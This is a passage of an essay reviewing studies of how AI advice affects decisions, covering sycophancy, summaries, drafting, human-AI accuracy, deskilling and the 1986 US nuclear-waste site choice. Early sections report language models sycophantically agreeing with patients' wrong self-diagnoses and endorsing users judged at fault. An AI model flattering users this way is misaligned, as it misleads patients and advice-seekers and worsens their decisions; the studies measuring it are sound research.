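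ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo did better with neutral patients than the 25% expected from random guessing, but the patient's opinion eliminated that advantage. Depending on the model, between 47% and 81% of wrong answers matched the patient's preferred diagnosis. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected by chance, which is too low a baseline because they chose the most plausible wrong answer as the patient's preference, and a model would probably choose that one more often than the others anyway. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the models tend to agree with patients, although some of it may have come from the patient's one-sided description of the symptoms.

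Telling the models to watch for biased patients had mixed results and made two of the six less accurate. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped every model, by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. For five of the models, passing the conversation to a second model, o1-mini, for the diagnosis helped more. However, o1-mini also diagnosed neutral patients more accurately than any of the six, so the improvement wasn't only due to resisting the patient's opinion.

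The simulated patients never gave up their wrong diagnosis, which is probably more stubborn than most real patients. The six models are all from 2024, and newer ones may resist better, though Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that when a manager gave a flawed instruction, some more recent models challenged it and others tended to comply.

Sycophancy is harder to detect in personal and political advice, which often lacks the correct answers, or at least the clear flaws, that these tests have. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from 11 models with advice written by people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 online forum posts in which readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' responses described the writer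 as not at fault in 51% of these cases.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, yet they rated the advice as better and trusted the model more. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have been better off with no adviser.

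### When the advice pulls people away from their first view

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without AI, and its results are more encouraging. The researchers gave 1,500 people ten decision tasks each from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market, dividing money with a stranger and saying how far they supported a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary model, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their final decision.

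The ordinary model was sycophantic, producing 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people leaning in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with a chat than without one. It should have grown if people simply followed the balance of arguments. The gap shrank significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and grew significantly in only one.

The likely explanation is that the minority of opposing arguments included points that people hadn't considered. Someone who already favours an option has probably thought of several reasons for it, so another adds little, while a good objection may be new. Conlon and Schwardmann found some support for this in the tasks with correct answers, where talking to the ordinary model improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

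It is harder to tell whether people made better decisions on subjective questions such as public policy. Their choices moved closer together, but that would also happen if the model nudged everyone towards the same answer, including a bad one. Participants felt more confident in their decisions, but people in Cheng's study also became more certain that they were in the right.

The ordinary model brought people closer together than the more sycophantic one did, although the sycophantic one didn't push them further apart than having no chat at all. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had wrongly predicted that the ordinary model would push people apart.

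The two studies' findings on whether users like sycophancy also seem to conflict, but the studies compared different levels of it. Cheng's participants preferred a model with roughly the usual level of agreement to one with much less. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a model with much more agreement than usual less useful and less enjoyable than one with the usual level. Users may like about as much agreement as commercial models already provide.

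The main uncertainty for institutions is whether officials would respond like these participants, who had only just formed their views and had no need to defend them. A minister who has announced a policy has more reason to use the supportive arguments and ignore the others.

### Reading the summary first

The order in which people read a summary and the evidence behind it can change their judgement, even if they see the same material. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with summaries of Amazon customer reviews. They asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, that a friend had asked them to buy. Participants rated each product after reading its description, and again after reading each of two further sources, an AI summary and a set of four customer reviews. The researchers used positive and negative versions of both, so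 half the task, in effect, was deciding what to do when the two sources disagreed.

Participants who saw the summary before the reviews moved about 0.9 points towards it on a five-point scale of attitudes to the product. Those who had already read the reviews moved about 0.4 points. The reviews had much the same influence whether they came first or second. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when people read them first.

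People also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. Telling people to be sceptical of AI may therefore do little, because many of these participants already said they preferred the reviews.

Government officials often receive a short summary with a long file, and the experiment suggests that reading the file can correct a misleading first impression. Everyone in the experiment saw the reviews, though, and a busy minister may read only the summary. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary of search results were less likely to click on the links below it. The experiment also involved choosing a dog leash rather than a policy, and its altered summaries were more one-sided than real ones.

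### What officials use language models for

Officials have described using language models for several kinds of work, some more closely tied to decisions than others. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Such questions are close to asking for a recommendation, but they are also a sensible way to invite disagreement.

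In March 2025, *New Scientist* published the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after obtaining them through a freedom of information request. He had asked which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, a question whose answer could shape policy.

Much official use of language models is less directly tied to decisions. In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with results published in June 2025, 20,000 civil servants used it for tasks such as drafting documents and summarising meetings. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That figure is based on users' own estimates and does not measure whether their advice to ministers changed.

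In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft court orders containing serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders. AI-generated text had reached the official record without adequate checking, but the cases don't show whether the tools affected how either judge wanted to rule. Similarly, Kristersson's statements and the records of Kyle's questions don't show what either politician would have decided without the model.

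AI drafting can influence a decision even when the writer's own view stays the same. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. A model then produced a version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited the AI version 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Over half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

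Other people then read both versions without knowing which was which. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most writers had said they didn't want to appear more extreme, but warning a new group that this could happen did not make them edit more or choose their own version more often. The distortion shrank but didn't disappear when the model worked from a full paragraph.

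If civil servants' drafts change in the same way, a minister could receive a recommendation that sounds more certain than the official who approved it was. The official might see nothing wrong with the draft, and the minister would have no obvious reason to ask how sure the official was. Röttger and colleagues found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and that AI text that distorted the writer's views more was also more persuasive.

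## Whether advice improves decisions, and which designs help

An advisory system can change many decisions without improving them. Researchers can test for improvement by comparing a person who uses the tool with the same person working alone, with the tool working alone, or with whichever of those two does better. These comparisons often give different results, and many studies report only the comparison with the person working alone.

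### Three comparisons

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that gave people equally accurate AI predictions for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds.

| Task | Person alone | Tool alone | Person with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

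For hotel reviews, the tool passes the first comparison because it raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points. It fails the other two because people would have been even more accurate if they had accepted every prediction.

People can pass the first comparison without any skill at judging advice, as long as the tool is better than they are. On the hotel reviews, someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would score 64%, halfway between the person's 55% and the tool's 73%. Someone who sided with the tool in a random 78% of disagreements would score 69%, the same as the participants. To beat the better of the two, a person has to know in which disagreements the tool is wrong. The participants could do this with birds, since choosing at random between answers that were 81% and 73% accurate would not have produced their score of 90%.

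Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform a tool at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That is plausible, but the tool's mistakes in the bird task may also have been easier to see.

The right comparison depends on what an institution can choose. If the law requires a judge to decide, comparing her decisions with and without the tool shows whether to give it to her. A hospital that wants to know what doctors add by reviewing an AI's readings needs to compare the reviewed readings with the AI's alone. If an institution is free to use either the person or the tool alone, it needs to compare the two together with whichever does better alone.

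### Averages across experiments

The 2024 paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations to combine scores from different tasks. People with a tool did 0.64 better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unaided people. But people with a tool did 0.23 worse than either the person alone or the tool alone, whichever was better (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

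When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall gain or loss against the better of people or AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover only generative AI and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better of people or AI alone. The two syntheses found the same pattern despite sharing almost no studies.

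The second figure in the newer synthesis is less reliable than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that tested the AI alone. Picking the higher scorer of the two in each experiment also favours it slightly, since some of its lead may be luck. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results cover creative work and speed as well as advice on decisions.

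A more accurate tool doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave some of them AI recommendations of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and assessed candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. Across experiments, though, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI helped people more when it was better than they were. Both findings can be true if the AI's lead in accuracy makes up for the lost effort only when that lead is large.

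### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial in which assisted doctors did worse than the model alone. In late 2023, 50 American doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had access to GPT-4.

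The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit is possible. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than the group without it (2 to 30).

The model's lead is less certain than the small difference between the doctors. It rests on three runs of the same six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined. Human clinicians had already selected and summarised the relevant facts. The scoring also rewarded listing findings for and against three diagnoses, which a model can do quickly, whereas the doctors had about ten minutes per case.

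Doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test these explanations. The result doesn't extend to every medical task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports another trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, and they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

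A trial of a live assistant gave a more favourable result for diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in spring 2025. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per consultation, and these included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment. The doctor's first choice was right more often with the assistant, by 9 percentage points, but that difference could have been due to chance.

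The Spanish trial's comparison group had no outside help, while Goh's had its usual reference sources, which may explain part of the difference between the trials' results. The Spanish trial also had at least one author affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant ran in the background even when doctors couldn't see it, which allows an unusually good test of over-reliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching first diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who didn't see it. Much of the apparent deference was therefore probably doctors making mistakes they would have made anyway. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points suggests some over-reliance, but the interval (−3 to 37) includes zero.

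The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, raising accuracy by 44 points, and to lower accuracy by 8 points in the easiest quarter. But the researchers defined difficulty by how unaided doctors had done in the same trial, with only about three unaided consultations per case. A case that those few doctors got wrong by chance would count as hard and then look easier with the assistant, and the reverse would happen with a case they got right by chance. This would exaggerate both results. The trial also found no significant difference between assisted doctors and the assistant alone, so it is evidence only on how assisted doctors compare with unaided ones.

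### Explanations

A remedy for over-reliance should help people reject wrong advice while still accepting right advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Participants worked on ten visual puzzles or ten questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with AI predictions that were right six times in ten. In the table, "corrected" means that the participant rejected a wrong prediction and found the right answer.

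| Task | Shown with the prediction | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
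| Visual puzzles | Explanation by a model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |

An explanation gives people something to check, so a visible flaw in the reasoning can lead them to reject the conclusion. On the LSAT, the model's explanations helped people both accept right predictions and correct wrong ones. People who saw them scored higher than the model, which got 60% on its own. The study had no unaided LSAT group, so it can't show whether they also outscored people working without the model.

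Explanations did not help with the visual puzzles. In a separate experiment, 27 people solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the prediction, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

The explanations of the visual puzzles may have been harder to check, because checking one could require solving the puzzle. A Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when engaging with them takes less effort than doing the task unaided.

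Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested GPT-4's explanations on 101 radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7 points more accurate than those who saw essentially just a diagnosis. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But the format of the advice had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where every format was right or every format was wrong.

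Explanations also cost time. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times as long as the plain ones.

### Displayed confidence

Confidence figures help people decide which recommendations to check more closely, provided the figures match how often the tool is right. A recommendation marked 55%, for example, deserves a closer check than one marked 98%. If the figures don't match, a wrong recommendation marked with high confidence may be more persuasive than one with no figure.

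On LSAT questions, people who were shown probabilities corrected more of the wrong predictions but followed fewer of the right ones, with both shares changing by 7.5 percentage points. Because right predictions were more common, accuracy fell slightly. Showing probabilities seems to have reduced over-reliance only by making people rely less on all predictions, although with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

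For the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities were the most accurate group, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction. They also found the probabilities clearer than explanations. Accuracy cues did raise doctors' scores in one trial. Confidence displays can help, but an institution should check whether people still follow the advice when it is right.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

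A tool could also show the relevant documents and leave the conclusion to the person. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this design in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents they could open with a click. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation.

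Everyone saw a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen without one. There is a hint in the pilot sessions, where the first participants had unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true and often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then set a five-minute limit and instead asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

People with good evidence and enough time may have little use for a system's verdict, but many offices use advisory systems because staff lack that time. Supplying links to sources is not enough either, since people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time in earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite.

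### Arguments for and against

Another design lists the reasons for and against each option without recommending one. This leaves people no recommendation to accept uncritically, and it shows them objections they might not look for themselves. Warren and colleagues describe this approach but don't test it.

The closest test is the radiology experiment's third format, which listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each. Radiologists who saw the list did not do significantly better than those without AI. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they still gave it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. Those who saw the list may have assumed that the model had already compared the alternatives.

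A ranked list still contains a recommendation, and this one gave reasons for each diagnosis but none against it. The result is therefore more a warning about ranked lists than evidence against balanced arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence on balanced arguments is more favourable, since the few opposing arguments a chatbot gave seemed to improve decisions. Balanced arguments require more reading, however, and are less helpful to people without the expertise to weigh them.

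### A first judgement before the advice

Many experiments ask people for their own judgement before showing them the advice. Doing the same at work could also protect people's independence, because someone who has already worked through a case can compare their answer with the tool's and may notice a conflict they would otherwise have missed.

People who answer before seeing the AI's prediction may also become attached to their first answer. In the staged puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting prediction by 42%. This resistance is useful only if confident people are more often right. Participants had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy rose only from 37% to 50%. If the 76% figure held for these puzzles, always following the AI would have raised their accuracy three times as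 much.

In the visual-puzzle experiment without a first judgement, people without AI scored 24.6%, while the groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The tool was right 60% of the time, so the assisted groups nearly matched or matched its accuracy. The participants and puzzles differed between studies, so this comparison does not directly test the effect of asking for a judgement first. But it suggests that a first judgement may reduce over-reliance mainly by making people rely less on all advice, including correct advice. Fogliato's direct comparison found no clear difference in accuracy, which would fit that explanation if following less wrong advice helped people about as much as following less correct advice hurt them.

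Asking people for a first judgement also makes them work through every case, so they lose much of the time that a tool might save. The extra work may have other benefits. Science News' *Is AI bad for critical thinking?* reports a small study in which people improved their critical thinking when they used a chatbot after partly working through a problem.

### Referring only some cases

An institution can let the tool decide the cases where its confidence is high and refer the rest to a person. Suppose a tool is right in 97% of 800 high-confidence cases and 60% of another 200. Referring those 200 to an official who is right in 80% of them would raise the total number of correct decisions from 896 to 936, but nobody would review the 24 high-confidence cases the tool got wrong.

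Cohen and colleagues calculated what a rule like this would have achieved with their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's prediction when the most likely answer was far enough ahead of the next one, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% because selective referral increased reliance on the AI. The share of right predictions followed would have risen from 76% to 95%, while the share of wrong predictions corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%.

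The calculation used answers from people who had seen every puzzle. People who receive only the difficult cases might take more care, or they might tire and lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue, as opinion rather than experimental result, that automating routine diagnosis would leave doctors with only the hardest cases and erode their expertise.

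Experiments give some support for dividing work between people and AI. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, and the average gain could have been due to chance. Their 2026 synthesis links division of labour to better results, but the experiments that used it may also have differed from the rest in other ways. A tool that settles some cases itself is also no longer only an adviser. An institution that must keep a person in charge could instead show the advice only in difficult cases, which might avoid the losses that the Spanish trial found in easy ones.

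### Direct answers and later mistakes

Spatola says tools that give direct answers, rather than supporting deliberation, weaken people's ability to detect later errors. He reports that people in his research relied on these tools more over time, then missed even obvious errors when the guidance was wrong. His article gives no sample size or effect size, and he describes the format only as "associated with" greater reliance, so it is weak evidence that direct answers cause the problem.

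In a randomised experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had each solution, which they could get by typing "answer?". On later problems without AI, people who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more often. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, across trials with 1,222 participants, the loss was about 0.42 standard deviations and occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

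Participants chose what to ask for, so those who asked for solutions may have been less able or less motivated from the start. The experiment also measured whether people could solve problems, not whether they could notice mistakes in advice. The results make Spatola's claim more plausible but don't confirm it.

### Loss of skill

Most of the randomised evidence concerns people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an experiment in which software engineers learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz if they had used AI. In another experiment, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. INSEAD Knowledge reports that students who could ask an AI for help at any time did better in training but substantially worse without it. The losses came from getting help with problems that were difficult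 but within their reach.

These results are a reason to worry about new caseworkers or junior doctors who start with a tool already in place. They are weaker evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have. The most direct evidence on that is a colonoscopy study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

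That is a large fall, but the study was observational. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that such records can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases. It proposes introducing checking tools to teams at random and regularly testing people without them. The tests would have to be large. In the paper's example, one test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the decline expected in a single period.

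Loss of skill could also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose officials decide 80% of cases correctly on their own and 85% with a tool. If their unaided accuracy later falls to 75% and their assisted accuracy to 83%, the tool's apparent benefit grows from 5 points to 8, even though the office is making worse decisions than when it first used the tool. An institution can detect this only if it keeps a record of its staff's accuracy before it introduced the tool.

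## Using advice to justify a decision

Advice can be useful to a decision-maker who doesn't intend to follow it. A minister who has already settled on a site may still commission a ranking, hoping it will put that site first and help defend the choice. Advice *influences* a decision if the decision would have been different with no advice or with different advice. It *justifies* a decision if the decision-maker cites it as a reason. Advice often does both, but it can do either alone.

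Martha Feldman and James March argued in 1981 that much of the information organizations gather serves as a signal and a symbol. They observed that organizations collect information they never use, ask for more while ignoring what they have, and gather much of the support for a decision after they have more or less made it.

Incentives explain part of this. Managers who ask for a study seldom bear its full cost. If a decision goes wrong, critics can always point to something the manager failed to find out, but they rarely complain about an unnecessary report. The rest is symbolic. Where people expect decisions to be rational, commissioning an analysis suggests that a manager is competent and takes the decision seriously, even if the analysis changes nothing. That reassurance is especially valuable when nobody will know for decades whether the decision was right, as with a nuclear-waste repository.

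Citing advice that had no influence on a decision isn't necessarily dishonest. An official may reach a sound view early and later find that the analysis supports it. Whether advice changed a decision is therefore a separate question from whether it supports that decision. The American choice of nuclear-waste sites in 1986 left enough documents to examine both questions.

### Choosing the first, third and fifth

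The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the US Energy Secretary to nominate at least five possible sites for an underground repository and then recommend three of them for detailed study. The study would include digging exploratory shafts and might cost as much as $1 billion per site (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987, *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*).

To compare the five sites, the U.S. Department of Energy (1986) used multiattribute utility analysis, a form of MCDA that can also account for uncertainty. It assessed safety for the first 10,000 years after the repository closed and for the 90,000 years after that. It assessed the period before closure on fourteen measures: eight for health and safety, three for the environment, one for socioeconomic effects and two for cost.

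In the table, 1 is the best rank. The long-term safety scores are the department's, as reproduced in Weiner and Quiggle's *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*.

| Site | Rock | Long-term safety (out of 100) | Health and safety before closure | Environment and socioeconomic effects | Cost | All pre-closure measures | Pre-closure measures without cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
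| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 99.98 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 99.99 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 99.98 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 99.99 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 99.76 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The overall ranking, which combined long-term safety with everything else, matched the ranking on all the pre-closure measures. Energy Secretary John Herrington chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which had ranked first, third and fifth.

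The Secretary of Energy gave his reasons for recommending Hanford in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986). The long-term safety scores were so close that they gave no site much practical advantage. Cost therefore determined the overall ranking, although the department's guidelines put it among the least important considerations. Without the two cost measures, Hanford moved from last to first on the pre-closure criteria. The law also required the Secretary to recommend sites in different kinds of rock where practicable, and Hanford was the only candidate in basalt.

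### Long-term safety

The argument about safety follows from the analysis if one accepts its scale. A site expected to release a hundredth of the legal limit of radioactive material scored 99.00, and a site expected to release a ten-thousandth scored 99.99. The department expected Hanford to release about 0.002 of the limit over 10,000 years and the best site about 0.0001, a twentyfold difference that changes the score by less than a quarter of a point.

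The bottom of this scale is set at such a bad outcome that every site scores near the top, as with the earthquake scale for hypothetical waste sites. That seems more defensible here, because releases far below the legal limit might do very little harm. But the department's staff had to judge how much the difference mattered.

Accepting that judgement removes an objection to Hanford, which had the worst long-term safety score of the five, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer Hanford.

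### Cost

Herrington was also right that cost determined the ranking. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), a report in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, gives the difference between the cheapest and most expensive sites as $4.38 billion. In sensitivity analysis, the overall order changed only under extreme assumptions, but those tests kept cost in the model.

The analysis doesn't show that cost should be ignored. Herrington gave long-term safety little role in separating the sites because they hardly differed on it, even though the guidelines made it the most important consideration. Swing weights follow the same reasoning, and they would have given cost a large role because the sites differed on it by billions of dollars. Herrington instead set cost aside because the guidelines gave it little importance.

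He had some answers to this. The cost estimates were preliminary, and Hanford's disadvantage shrank if the department discounted spending that was decades away. He was also choosing sites to study and could consider cost again before choosing one to build on. The department had given cost a low priority in guidelines it issued in 1984, before he saw the results.

These are reasons to give cost less weight, but Hanford might still have ranked poorly. Weiner and Quiggle asked 15 students to make the value judgements that five of the department's managers had made for the original analysis, while keeping the department's ratings of the sites. The students all attended one environmental college in Washington State, and only three judged each measure, so their values hardly represent the public's. But cost mattered much less to them and no longer dominated the result, and Hanford still came only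 fourth on the pre-closure measures, with 57.7 points against 71.3 for Richton Dome.

Herrington also wrote that the government would choose a more expensive site only if its long-term safety and other technical qualities justified the expense. That makes Hanford harder to defend as a candidate, because if all five sites were already near the top of the safety scale, further study was unlikely to find enough extra safety at Hanford to justify its cost. Studying it made more sense as a backup in case the other sites turned out to have serious flaws.

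### Different kinds of rock

The law on rock types gives the best reason for including Hanford, and that reason doesn't depend on ignoring cost. Three of the five sites were in salt and might share a flaw, so choosing different kinds of rock provided insurance. The only way to get three kinds was to choose Yucca Mountain, Hanford and one salt site.

But the rule doesn't determine which salt site to choose. The analysis ranked Richton Dome above Deaf Smith, so following both its ranking and the rule on rock types would have meant choosing Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Hanford. The choice of Deaf Smith over Richton Dome is therefore the weakest part of the justification, although Hanford's last-place ranking attracted more attention.

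Herrington acknowledged that the two salt sites were closely matched. Deaf Smith did slightly better when cost was excluded, and also on environmental and socioeconomic effects and on health effects at or near the site. Richton Dome did slightly better on all the pre-closure measures combined, and on health and safety when transport deaths were included. He preferred Deaf Smith partly because it ranked in the top three under most combinations of measures, while Richton Dome ranged from first to fourth.

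Counting combinations is a poor way to compare sites. The same measures appear in several combinations, so one advantage can be counted more than once. The count also depends on which combinations someone chooses to examine. The case for Deaf Smith was not absurd, but it relied on setting aside cost and, in one comparison, deaths that would happen away from the site.

The department had a good reason not to choose the three top-ranked sites automatically. It explained in the foreword to the analysis that the three best individual sites might not make the best set, and that a separate report would examine the advantages of other combinations. The Secretary discussed rock types in the recommendation but did not systematically compare the possible sets of three sites.

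Keeney (1987), who had been a consultant to the department, made that comparison in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize*. He estimated that one other set of three sites was better than the set Herrington chose by the equivalent of $100–400 million. Studying sites one after another would have saved far more, the equivalent of $1.7–2.0 billion, mainly because the government might not have needed to study all three. The estimates depend on uncertain costs, and Keeney recommended a fuller analysis, but they suggest that the department had left out the most useful question, which was whether to study the sites one at a time.

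In *A Review of the High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) thought the site analysis was well done, despite doubts about some probabilities, scales and trade-offs. But they called the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing". That criticism seems a little harsh on the argument about rock types, but fair on the treatment of cost and the choice between the salt sites.

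### What the National Academy board endorsed

Herrington quoted the National Academy of Sciences' Board on Radioactive Waste Management to support setting the ranking aside. The board had written that the main use of such a method was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision", not to make the decision. It also agreed that the department had to consider rock types, the chance of licensing a site and the best set of sites to study.

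This supports Herrington's right to depart from the ranking, but not how he did so. The board had reviewed the long-term safety analysis for all five sites and the pre-closure analysis for only one. At its own request, it had not seen the overall rankings or the proposed recommendation. It praised the method and its implementation, so a reader who saw only the quotation might have thought the board had reviewed much more.

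The board had also advised the department twice in writing to bring outside experts into the scoring, but the department used its own experts and those of its contractors instead. The board found no sign of bias but warned that the lack of outside judgements could raise concerns about bias. The Washington State Legislature later cited the absence of independent experts when it declared the selection process flawed.

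### The charge of politics

All three states objected as soon as the department announced its choice. Washington's governor, Booth Gardner, called it a "political decision", while Herrington said the reasons were technical and scientific, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Three Locations Picked as Likely Nuclear Dump*. An environmental campaigner suspected the department favoured Hanford because the government already owned the land.

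The most specific accusation came in October, in a letter from four members of Congress reported in The Radioactive Exchange's *Congressmen Say DOE Documents Reveal Manipulation of HLW Site Data* (1986). They said internal documents proved that the department had distorted its own analysis to select Hanford and avoid Richton Dome. They also accused it of manipulating data and weights to reach a set of sites it had already chosen. This is consistent with the weakness in the case for Deaf Smith, but poor reasoning could also explain that weakness.

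On the day he announced the three sites, Herrington also postponed the search for a second repository, which had focused on eastern and midwestern states. The evidence of political calculation is clearer for this decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Politics Affected Nuclear Waste Site Decision, Papers Indicate* described documents in which officials had weighed the political effects of at least six options. They expected the one they chose to bring great political benefit in the East and a severe backlash in the West. The documents make it more plausible that politics also affected the choice of western sites, but they don't establish it.

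Congress ended the dispute in December 1987 by directing the department to study only Yucca Mountain. According to Weiner and Quiggle, no methodical analysis supported that choice, and Congress apparently considered only whether it was politically feasible. The decision matched the department's advice, since Yucca Mountain was its top-ranked site, but this is no more evidence of influence than when the caseworker and her tool agreed from the start.

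### Blame for following and overriding advice

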